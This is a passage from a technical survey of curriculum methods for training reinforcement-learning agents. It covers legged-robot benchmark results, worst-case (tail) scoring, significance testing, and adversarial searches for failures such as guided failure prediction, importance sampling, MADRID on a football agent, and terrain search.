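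For every robot except Spot, the methods that lead on the hardest quarter of the d = 0.25 levels also lead on the mean. Gilewicz and colleagues conclude that methods with higher means do not achieve them by doing worse on their hardest levels. This holds for these levels, but on W01-TEK the two scores could hardly have had different leaders. The agreement is stronger evidence on Barkour, where Terrain-CL scores 60.1% overall and 51.9% on its hardest quarter.

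The W01-TEK levels at full difficulty are a better test of the tail, because the terrain there matters a great deal and the robot can still solve many of the levels:

| Method (W01-TEK, d = 1) | Mean | Tail |
|---|---|---|
| Terrain-CL | 43.5 | 24.6 |
| ACCEL-grow | 42.2 | 23.6 |
| DR-mixed | 42.2 | 22.6 |
| ACCEL | 39.5 | 19.9 |
| SFL (modified) | 40.3 | 18.3 |
| DR-easy | 37.8 | 17.2 |
| DR | 36.0 | 16.0 |

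ACCEL-grow is a version of ACCEL whose edits also push levels further from flat. Terrain-CL leads DR by 8.6 points on the tail and 7.5 on the mean. The easy start alone no longer accounts for much of this lead, since DR-easy scores only about a point higher than DR on the tail. The true tail scores could all be lower, because cross-fitted scores tend to be too high when ranking is poor.

On the other robots, agents succeed too rarely at full difficulty for most levels to be ranked. Barkour agents trained with DR succeed 1.0% of the time, so they fail all four episodes on at least 96% of levels. The "worst quarter" is an arbitrary selection from these tied levels, so DR's reported tail score of 0.7% on Barkour is close to its average success rate over all levels. DR's true CVaR there could well be 0.

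The test could not reliably measure a much smaller tail, because the worst 1% of 2,048 levels is only 20 levels, and four episodes are too few to choose them well.

### Random commands limit success

Some failures are unavoidable because a robot that perfectly follows a command to turn while walking can move in a curve and finish too close to where it started. According to Gilewicz and colleagues, a robot that followed every test command exactly would go far enough in about 95% of Barkour's episodes, 70% of Go1's and Go2's, and 62% of Spot's.

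The failure rate overstates regret. Terrain-CL's Go1 agents fail 39% of the episodes on their worst quarter of levels, but about 30% of episodes would fail even with perfect walking on flat ground. Their regret, measured as lost successes, is probably nearer 9 points than 39. The commands also shrink the differences between methods, since the success rates of a perfect Go1 agent and a poor one can differ by at most about 70 points.

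Random commands affect learnability in the same way as the coin toss in the earlier example. If a Go1 agent succeeds 70% of the time on a level it has mastered, the level's learnability is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, close to the maximum of 0.25, so SFL may keep selecting it. Training commands include slower speeds than test commands, which lowers the success rate on mastered levels and can bring it even closer to 0.5.

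### A different SFL

The benchmark's version of SFL is robust PLR with learnability as the score, which Gilewicz and colleagues describe as an approximation. It is therefore a different algorithm from the SFL that led in mazes.

The modified SFL searches far fewer levels than the original by Rutherford and colleagues. It scores about 21,000 new random levels over a whole Go1 run, while the original draws 25,000 each time it rebuilds its training set in the maze experiments. Most of the new Go1 levels are too hard to have any measurable learnability, so a small sample contains few useful ones. SFL's poor tail scores on the robots are therefore weak evidence against the original method.

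Comparing the modified SFL with robust PLR gives better evidence about the score itself, because the two methods differ only in that the first scores levels by learnability and the second by PVL. On the random levels of W01-TEK, Go1, Go2 and Barkour, learnability did slightly worse than PVL, both on average and on the tail. On held-out terrain it did better on all five robots, by 8 points on Barkour, 5 on Spot and less than 3 on the others.

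With easy starting levels, the same comparison can be made between ACCEL-grow, which uses PVL, and ACCEL-SFL, a variant that differs only in using learnability. Learnability raised the mean on Barkour from 51.1% to 59.9% and on Go1 from 49.4% to 57.0%, but lowered it on W01-TEK from 91.2% to 83.8%, so neither score is better on every robot.

### Levels that no agent solved

The benchmark also gives full-difficulty scores for only the levels that at least one agent solved. Comparing these with the unfiltered scores suggests that at least one agent solved about 98% of levels for W01-TEK, 89% for Go1, 57% for Barkour and 51% for Go2. About half of the Go2 levels went unsolved in 280 attempts.

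The filter hardly changes the comparison between methods. It removes the same levels for all of them, levels on which no agent succeeds, so every method's score rises by nearly the same factor. On Go2, for example, Terrain-CL rises from 3.0% to 5.9% and ACCEL from 4.4% to 8.6%.

Some of the excluded levels may be possible, particularly those with gaps. None of the tested methods gets Go2 across a 1 cm gap half the time, but W01-TEK crosses gaps of more than 5 cm with most methods. If better training could get Go2 across such gaps, the filter excludes residual failures that a worst-case test is supposed to find.

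A single success in 280 attempts is also weak evidence of what the best possible agent could achieve. It may have come from an unusually easy command on a level that no agent can pass reliably.

### How to read the top groups

The benchmark summarises its results with *top groups*. A top group contains the method with the highest average and every method that is not significantly worse. There are 20 groups, one for each combination of five robots and four sets of levels: random levels at d = 0.25, 0.5 and 1, and the held-out terrain. Terrain-CL is in 13 of them, ACCEL in 11 and DR in none. This count leaves out the tail scores, so it does not measure performance on the worst levels.

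A method can enter a top group because its results vary so much that a difference from the leader is hard to prove. On W01-TEK at d = 0.25, ACCEL-grow leads with 91.2%. PAIRED+BiBC, in which the two PAIRED agents copy each other, averages 70.3% with a standard deviation of 26.4 points between seeds. The test gives p ≈ 0.15, so PAIRED+BiBC is included in the top group. DR-easy averages 90.2%, and a user would surely prefer it to PAIRED+BiBC, but its standard deviation is only 0.7 points, which gives p ≈ 0.03 and excludes it.

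The problem is worst on Go2, where the agent never learns to walk in some training runs. At d = 0.25, SFL is in the top group with an average of 22.0% and a standard deviation of 10.5, although Terrain-CL averages 34.1%. Robust PLR is excluded from that group even though its average is higher than SFL's and its results vary much less. Three of SFL's five top-group places come from Go2. Excluding Go2, Terrain-CL is in 10 of 16 top groups and ACCEL is in 7.

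The significance tests are not corrected for the number of comparisons. Comparing the leader with the 13 other methods in each of 20 groups requires 260 tests, of which at least 13 or so would be significant by chance if all the methods were equally good. The groups also overlap, since they use the same agents and the levels at d = 0.25 and 0.5 are the same terrain at different strengths. A count of 13 against 11 is therefore not good evidence that Terrain-CL is better than ACCEL. DR's absence from all 20 is much harder to attribute to chance, and on Go1 and Barkour it trails by more than 25 points on the easiest set.

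Spot is an exception to most of these patterns. Its agents succeed about 61% of the time on flat ground, close to the maximum the commands allow, but all fourteen methods score between 14.1% and 17.9% at d = 0.25. PAIRED+BiBC leads on every set of levels for Spot and reaches 23.2% on held-out terrain, against 11.9% for Terrain-CL. On Go2, the same method succeeds 0.2% of the time. The benchmark supports trying Terrain-CL first on a new robot, but its results for one robot can be a poor guide to another.

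The rankings might also change with more training. On Go1 and Barkour, success was still rising after a billion steps, and methods that start with harder levels may need longer to catch up.

### A smaller gap in the 2025 MuJoCo benchmark

The advantage over DR was much smaller in an earlier robot benchmark. *Beyond Discrete Environments* (Chang, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared seven methods, including DR, robust PLR, ACCEL and PAIRED, on six standard robots in the MuJoCo physics simulator. Its levels change the robot's physics instead of the terrain. During training, gravity and motor strength vary by up to 30% in either direction, but for a swimming robot, the fluid's thickness varies instead of gravity.

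They tested the agents at three fixed settings and divided the returns by the best average return on the unmodified robot. Averaging their published scores over the six robots gives these results:

| Test setting | DR | Robust PLR | ACCEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motors 22% weaker | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Motors 45% weaker, gravity or viscosity 11% higher | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Motors 45% weaker, gravity or viscosity 33% higher | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.39 |

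ACCEL led on four of the six robots in the two harder settings. Its lead over DR grew from about 2 points to 9 as the tests moved outside the training range, but Chang and colleagues say the gains were smaller than they had expected. They also found no clear trend in the levels any of the methods selected during training, so the methods may not have produced much of a curriculum.

The study reports averages over five seeds at three chosen settings and gives no tail score. Even its hardest setting tests how agents cope with one particular change, not how they do on the worst of many. The study also has no control like DR-easy, though it probably had less need for one. Every method learned to control the unmodified robots, and DR kept 92% of the best return in the mildest test, so random levels were already suitable for learning.

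W01-TEK fits the same pattern, since DR succeeds on 84.5% of its mild levels and the best method improves on that by only 7 points. On Go1 and Barkour, where most random training levels were far too hard, choosing levels better roughly doubled or tripled the success rate. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues found a similar effect in their grid worlds, where DR caught up once most of the random problems were solvable. In all three studies, a curriculum's lead over DR depended heavily on how difficult the random levels were.

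## Evidence from searching for failures after training

The tail scores in mazes, navigation and walking come from random samples of levels, which can miss rare failures. If an agent fails on 1 in 100,000 of the generator's levels, about 90% of samples of 10,000 levels would not include the failure, so the agent would usually get the same CVaR as one without that weakness.

Such a rare failure also has almost no effect on the average return, so ordinary training puts little pressure on the agent to unlearn it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a version of this for their mouse that runs to the corner instead of to the cheese. If returns lie between 0 and 1 and the cheese is outside the corner in a share α of training levels, ignoring the cheese lowers the mouse's average return by at most α, which is 0.00001 if there is one such level in 100,000. A training method that gets within ε of the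 best average return can produce such a mouse whenever α is no larger than ε.

An adversarial search looks for these failures deliberately, with the results so far guiding which levels it tries next.

### The steps of a search

In the maze, a simple search could work like this:

1. **Propose.** Generate some random mazes.
2. **Run.** Let the agent play ten episodes in each.
3. **Score.** Estimate the agent's regret from its average return and the shortest route.
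4. **Keep.** Store the mazes with the highest scores in an archive.
5. **Mutate.** Copy a stored maze, move a wall or the goal, and go back to step 2 with the copy.
6. **Confirm.** When the budget runs out, play fresh episodes on every maze in the archive and report only the new results.

Steps 1 to 5 resemble ACCEL's training loop, except that the agent no longer learns. The score has to be regret, or success on levels known to be solvable, so that the archive does not fill up with unsolvable mazes.

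The last step is necessary because a search picks out levels where the agent was unlucky as well as levels that are difficult. If the agent's true success rate is 0.5 on each of 10,000 levels and it plays ten episodes on each, it will fail every episode on about ten levels (10,000 × 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 9.8). A search would store those ten levels as total failures, but in ten fresh episodes the agent would solve each of them about five times.

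A search that tests more levels needs more fresh episodes to confirm the failures it finds. Among a million levels that an agent solves half the time, about 977 would show no successes in ten episodes, and about one of those would also show none in ten fresh episodes. With 20 fresh episodes, the agent would almost certainly succeed at least once on each of the 977. Even then, a level with no successes in 20 fresh episodes could have a true success rate of up to about 14%, the 95% upper limit.

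### Learning from weaker versions of the agent

If an agent succeeds on nearly every candidate, nearly all the scores are the same and the optimiser has too few failures to guide its search. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, faced this problem with a simulated humanoid that had to stay standing. After fewer than 300,000 episodes of training, a typical agent fell once in 110,000 episodes. Their other task was driving in the racing simulator TORCS, where any collision with a wall counted as a failure.

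They solved this by learning from earlier versions of the same agent, which failed more often. During training, they recorded each episode's starting conditions, how far training had progressed, how much random noise the agent's actions contained, and whether the agent failed. They then trained a neural network on these records to predict the probability of failure. For driving, the starting conditions were 12 numbers describing the track, and for the humanoid, they were its joint positions.

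To search for a failure, they drew 1,000 random tracks or 10,000 random poses, ran the agent only on the one with the highest predicted probability of failure, and repeated this until it failed. The search therefore screened random levels and did not mutate them. The table gives the median number of episodes needed to find one failure, across five agents per task:

| Task | Random testing | Guided search | Median saving |
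|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 | 198 times |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100 times |

For the humanoid, the predictor screened about 330,000 poses over 33 rounds. The method saves episodes because a prediction takes far less computation than a simulation. The expected time to find a fall was 77 hours with random testing and 6 minutes with the guided search, which also needed 70 minutes to train the predictor.

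Uesato and colleagues also tried a simpler search that replayed the starting conditions of failures from training. On the humanoid, it usually found a failure in fewer episodes than random testing, with a median of 10,000. But one agent no longer failed from any of the replayed starting poses, although it still fell from others. Similarly, an agent trained on a buffer of stored levels could master those levels and still have the underlying weakness.

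The guided search assumes that weaker versions of the agent fail in ways related to the final agent's failures, so it would probably miss a flaw that developed only at the end of training. Comparing curricula is also harder because domain randomisation records results on all kinds of random levels, while ACCEL records results largely on edited ones, so the two predictors would not be equally good at finding failures. Researchers could avoid this difference by saving earlier versions of every agent and running them all on the same random levels.

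In the driving experiment, Uesato and colleagues also found that training the agent on tracks with sharper turns than those in the test made its rare failures about twenty times less frequent. They chose the harder tracks by hand, so the result supports training on difficult levels but not any particular automatic curriculum.

### Recovering the failure rate

A search does not by itself show how common failures are, because it chooses levels for their difficulty. Crashing once in five episodes of a guided search is compatible with crashing once in 1,000 episodes on random tracks. Uesato and colleagues recover the second figure by *importance sampling*, which chooses difficult levels more often and then gives each failure on them less weight:

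estimated failure rate = (1/n) Σₜ Wₜ Cₜ, where Wₜ = P(xₜ) / Q(xₜ)

Here Cₜ is 1 if episode t fails and 0 otherwise. P is the probability of drawing level xₜ at random, and Q is its probability under the new rule. Their rule draws a level at random and accepts it with probability √f, where f is the predicted probability of failure on that level. They prove that the square root gives the estimate with the lowest variance if the predictions are correct.

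Suppose 1% of tracks have sharp bends. The agent crashes on these 9% of the time and on other tracks once in 10,000 episodes, so its overall failure rate is about 1 in 1,000. If the predictions are correct, the rule accepts a sharp track with probability 0.3 and any other track with probability 0.01. Sharp tracks then make up 23% of the test instead of 1%, and 1,000 episodes produce about 21 crashes instead of one. Each crash on a sharp track is counted as 1/23 of a crash, so the estimated failure rate is still about 1 in 1,000, but it is based on about 21 crashes.

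In the driving experiment, 750 episodes were enough to estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three of its true value with 95% confidence, while random testing needed 11,000. For the humanoid, 15,000 episodes were enough, while random testing needed 510,000.

The estimate becomes unreliable when the predictor gives a very low probability to levels where the agent fails. The test rarely includes these levels, and a single failure on one of them can have a very large weight. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) limits the weights by mixing the two sampling rules. For example, if one level in ten comes from the original distribution, no weight can exceed 10.

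He, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, use a similar mixture when they collect training data from situations where a robot is likely to fail. They point out that reweighting cannot add situations missing from the collected data. They train a specialist policy on the data from likely failures and, in most of their tasks, let it take over when the predicted risk is high. These systems failed 59–67% less often than the original policies in walking and object-handling tasks.

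### Choosing the most reliable agent

Uesato and colleagues also used their estimator to choose among 50 versions of a humanoid agent, saved at regular intervals during training. In random testing, 36 of the 50 never failed, so the results gave no basis for choosing among those 36. The guided estimator quickly found failures in the weaker versions. The agent they selected with it was more than three times as robust, measured by the expected number of episodes before a failure.

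The check on these choices used 160,000 random episodes per version and took 231 days of processor time in total. Reliability did not rise steadily during training, and the last version was not a dependable choice. Comparisons of curricula often test only the final agent from each run, so one method could look less reliable than another merely because training stopped at a bad moment.

### MADRID and the football team

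A search for only the single worst level may keep finding the same weakness. Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity*, therefore searched for many different situations in which an agent does badly. They applied their method, MADRID, to TiZero, which plays 11-a-side football in a simulator. TiZero had trained for 45 days with a hand-made curriculum and matches against itself, and was the strongest system for this game at the time.

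A level is a starting position for the ball and the 20 outfield players, or 42 coordinates. MADRID divides the pitch into 160 cells according to where the ball starts and keeps the worst level found for TiZero in each cell. It repeats the grid for each of 51 *reference policies*, which are teams to compare TiZero with. The reference policies are 48 versions of TiZero saved during training and the simulator's easy, medium and hard built-in teams. The archive can hold 8,160 levels.

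The best possible play from each position is unknown, so MADRID estimates regret by giving the reference policy TiZero's place in the match:

estimated regret = V(reference, TiZero) − V(TiZero, TiZero)

V is 1 if the first team named scores, −1 if its opponent scores, and 0 if neither scores within 128 steps. MADRID averages over four repetitions. If the reference team scores against TiZero in three of four attempts, the fourth is goalless, and TiZero playing itself produces no goals, the estimate is 0.75.

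*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024), a doctoral thesis that restates the study, describes this quantity as a lower bound on the true regret. An ideal team would do at least as well as the reference team, so the true regret is at least this large. This kind of comparison also checks solvability, because if another team consistently does better, that proves a better result was possible.

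MADRID starts with random levels and creates new ones by adding small random shifts to the coordinates of stored levels. A new level replaces a stored one if it has higher estimated regret for the same cell and reference policy. Samvelyan and colleagues ran MADRID for 5,000 iterations with three random seeds and compared it with two baselines. The *random baseline* drew new levels and kept no archive. The *targeted baseline* kept the same kind of archive but filled it only with new random levels.

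On random levels, the average estimated regret was slightly below zero because TiZero was generally better than the reference policies. The targeted baseline did about as well as MADRID early on but then fell behind, which suggests that editing bad levels finds worse ones more efficiently than continuing to sample levels at random. In about 90% of the levels MADRID found, a nominally weaker reference policy outperformed TiZero. The reference policies scored against TiZero about 70% of the time, and most of the other attempts ended without a goal.

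These percentages may be somewhat too high. The study doesn't describe rerunning the archived levels, and luck can strongly affect results from only four repetitions. If a reference team has a 30% chance of scoring from a certain position, it will score in all four attempts about 0.8% of the time, and the archive favours these cases. Luck also inflates the targeted baseline's scores, so it is unlikely to explain all of MADRID's lead over that baseline. The random baseline has no archive, so its scores aren't inflated in this way and the comparison with it is less fair.

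The recordings are more convincing than the percentages because they show recognisable mistakes. TiZero passed to clearly offside players, shot into its own goal without pressure, and ran back and forth with the ball for no apparent reason. Its players sprinted constantly, which made their shots less accurate and left them unable to stop an opponent who walked past them with the ball.

Different reference policies exposed different weaknesses. The later versions of TiZero exposed those with the highest estimated regret. The built-in teams most often exposed TiZero's hesitation before shooting, and they also passed to better-placed teammates when TiZero did not. Earlier versions of an agent may share its weaknesses, so references with a different origin are valuable. Mead and colleagues describe the same difficulty with PAIRED in mazes that require a key. When the protagonist can't use the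 key, the antagonist probably can't either, because it trained on the same levels.

MADRID tested a single system, so it does not show whether an automatic curriculum would have removed these weaknesses. The 90% figure is a share of the archive, so it does not describe football in general. Importance sampling could not easily convert it into a failure rate, because the probability of reaching a particular level through a long chain of edits is usually unknown.

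### Why the worst failure found is only a lower bound

A confirmed regret of 0.6 on one level shows that the agent's maximum regret is at least 0.6, apart from the remaining sampling error. The maximum may be higher, because the search visited only some of the levels. When the regret estimates use reference policies, the true regret may also be higher than the estimate on the levels the search visited.

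A search that finds a failure is more informative than one that doesn't. One confirmed failure on a solvable level refutes the claim that an agent solves every solvable level, but a search that finds no failure may have been too short or used the wrong edits. Suppose the worst confirmed regret is 0.6 for agent X and 0.3 for agent Y. Y could still have a regret of 0.9 in a maze that the search missed because the maze is difficult only when three specific walls are all in place. The comparison is good evidence that Y has the lower worst-case regret only if the search was about equally likely to find each agent's worst failures.

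Random sampling complements the search because it can put an upper limit on how common failures are. A search may find a failure with a regret of 0.9 without showing whether it affects one level in 20,000 or one in a billion. If the failure depends on a recognisable structure, such as a particular arrangement of walls, researchers can generate millions of mazes and count how many contain that structure without running the agent.

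### Comparing curriculum methods by search

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have used adversarial search to compare agents trained with several UED methods, but existing work shows fairly clearly what such a comparison would need.

Researchers should search for failures with the same budget for every agent. Suppose each candidate level has a 1 in 1,000 chance of exposing a failure in agent X and a 1 in 2,000 chance for agent Y. If researchers test X on 500 levels and Y on 4,000, they have a 39% chance of finding a failure in X and an 86% chance in Y, so Y looks worse although its failures are harder to find. The budget should include the episodes used to train a failure predictor and to confirm the results. Researchers should also report the worst failure found after, for example, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 episodes, because a method that does better after a short search may not do better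 after a long one.

A search that edits mazes the way ACCEL does will tend to find the kinds of maze that ACCEL trained on, which could make ACCEL's agents look more robust than they are. A search guided by PVL would miss levels that an agent never solves, which are the most serious residual failures. Using random sampling, mutation and a learned predictor together would make the results depend less on any one method.

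The number of archived levels is a poor measure of how many weaknesses an agent has, since 500 edits of one maze may all expose the same mistake. *The Pursuit of Diversity* (2025) compares two search algorithms on agents that park, drive and walk. It groups failures by what the agent did, such as the path it drove, and counts each group as one distinct failure.

How researchers can check that a level is solvable depends on the environment. In a maze, they can run a path search on every edited level. Uesato and colleagues took the humanoid's starting poses from successful runs of a separately trained agent, so standing was possible from every pose. On terrain, researchers can require that some other agent succeeds, as Gilewicz and colleagues do for their random levels. Researchers should separately report the levels that every available agent fails, since some may still be solvable.

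All methods need the same number of fresh episodes per archived level to confirm the failures found by the search. If an agent's results are inconsistent, the search has more lucky and unlucky streaks to select from, so without confirmation the agent's failures would look worse than they are.

**Replaying each method's failures on the others.** Suppose a search against three methods finds 100 confirmed failures for each, and the researchers then run every agent on all 300 levels:

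| Levels found by searching against | Success of X | Success of Y | Success of Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Y | 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Z | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0 |

The diagonal cells are zero because each set of levels was selected for one method's failures, so only the other cells help to rank the methods. Y solves most of the levels on which X or Z fails, while X and Z also fail on most of the levels on which Y fails. The searches alone would have made the three methods look equally fragile.

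The replay should include agents from other seeds of the same method. If one ACCEL agent fails on a level that four other ACCEL agents solve, the failure probably comes from that training run and not from the curriculum.

*COvolve* (Sygkounas, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) builds a table of this kind during training. A language model writes both the environments and the policies as Python programs, and each policy runs for 100 episodes in each environment. The newest policy often did worse in older environments, which a test in only the newest environment would have missed. The results were not averaged over seeds because each run produced different environments, so the scores were not comparable. Replaying every failure on every agent would solve this problem in a UED comparison.

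### Terrain that defeats legged robots

The closest existing study compares three ways of choosing training terrain, though none of them is a UED method. *Generating Diverse Challenging Terrains for Legged Robots Using Quality-Diversity Algorithm* (Esquerre-Pourtère, Kim and Park, 2025) searches for terrains that make the controllers of two simulated robots fail, the two-legged Cassie and the four-legged ANYmal. Each terrain combines eight smooth or flat-topped bumps and is described by 64 numbers. The search keeps a varied archive of terrains, as MADRID does, but sorts them by how the robot fails, such as by stumbling or drifting off course.

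The search ran the robot 20 times on each terrain and scored the terrain by the average penalty minus the variation between runs. This favours terrains on which the robot fails consistently over those on which it fails by chance. For the robot Cassie, the search used about 4 million episodes, took about eight hours on two graphics cards and produced 930 terrains. One was a narrow platform on which Cassie always veered to one side. This happened only at a particular width, so a hand-made test could easily have missed it.

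The researchers then continued training the original controllers in three ways: on hand-made terrain only, on a half-and-half mixture of hand-made and hard random terrain, and on a half-and-half mixture of hand-made and searched terrain. They tested the results on terrains that they had kept out of training, again with 20 runs on each. The table gives success rates in per cent:

| Robot and test terrain | Trained on hand-made | Hand-made and hard random | Hand-made and searched |
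|---|---|---|---|
| Cassie, hand-made | 99.7 | 98.4 | 99.9 |
| Cassie, hard random | 92.8 | 98.2 | 99.0 |
| Cassie, searched | 74.3 | 87.6 | 95.7 |
| ANYmal, hand-made | 97.1 | 97.6 | 98.0 |
| ANYmal, hard random | 86.5 | 95.4 | 97.6 |
| ANYmal, searched | 59.8 | 87.6 | 91.4 |

The three ANYmal controllers are within a point of each other on hand-made terrain but up to 32 points apart on searched terrain. For Cassie, even the order changes, as training on hand-made terrain alone beats training on the mixture with hard random terrain by 1.3 points on the hand-made test but loses by 13.3 on the searched one.

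The controller trained on searched terrain has an advantage in the searched test because its training and test terrains come from the same archive and may be similar. Its lead on hard random terrain is better evidence of general improvement, since the controller it beats was trained on that kind of terrain. That lead is only 0.8 points for Cassie and 2.2 for ANYmal.

Esquerre-Pourtère and colleagues do not guarantee that every terrain is passable, so some of the remaining failures may be unavoidable. At least one failure was avoidable, because the ANYmal controller trained on searched terrain got past an obstacle without difficulty that had stopped the original controller.

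The search also ran only against the original controllers, which had trained on hand-made terrain. The controllers that continued on hand-made terrain probably kept more of the original weaknesses than the others, so the archive may be especially hard for them. The other controllers may have developed new weaknesses that the archive does not test. A new search against each of the three would show whether the other controllers still perform better.

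At eight hours per search, this would be quick for three controllers but slow for a large benchmark. Searching against all 70 agents that Gilewicz and colleagues trained for each robot would take 560 hours per robot. That is longer than the training took for all five robots, although the training ran on faster hardware. Comparing four or five leading methods with five seeds each would take 160 to 200 hours per robot.
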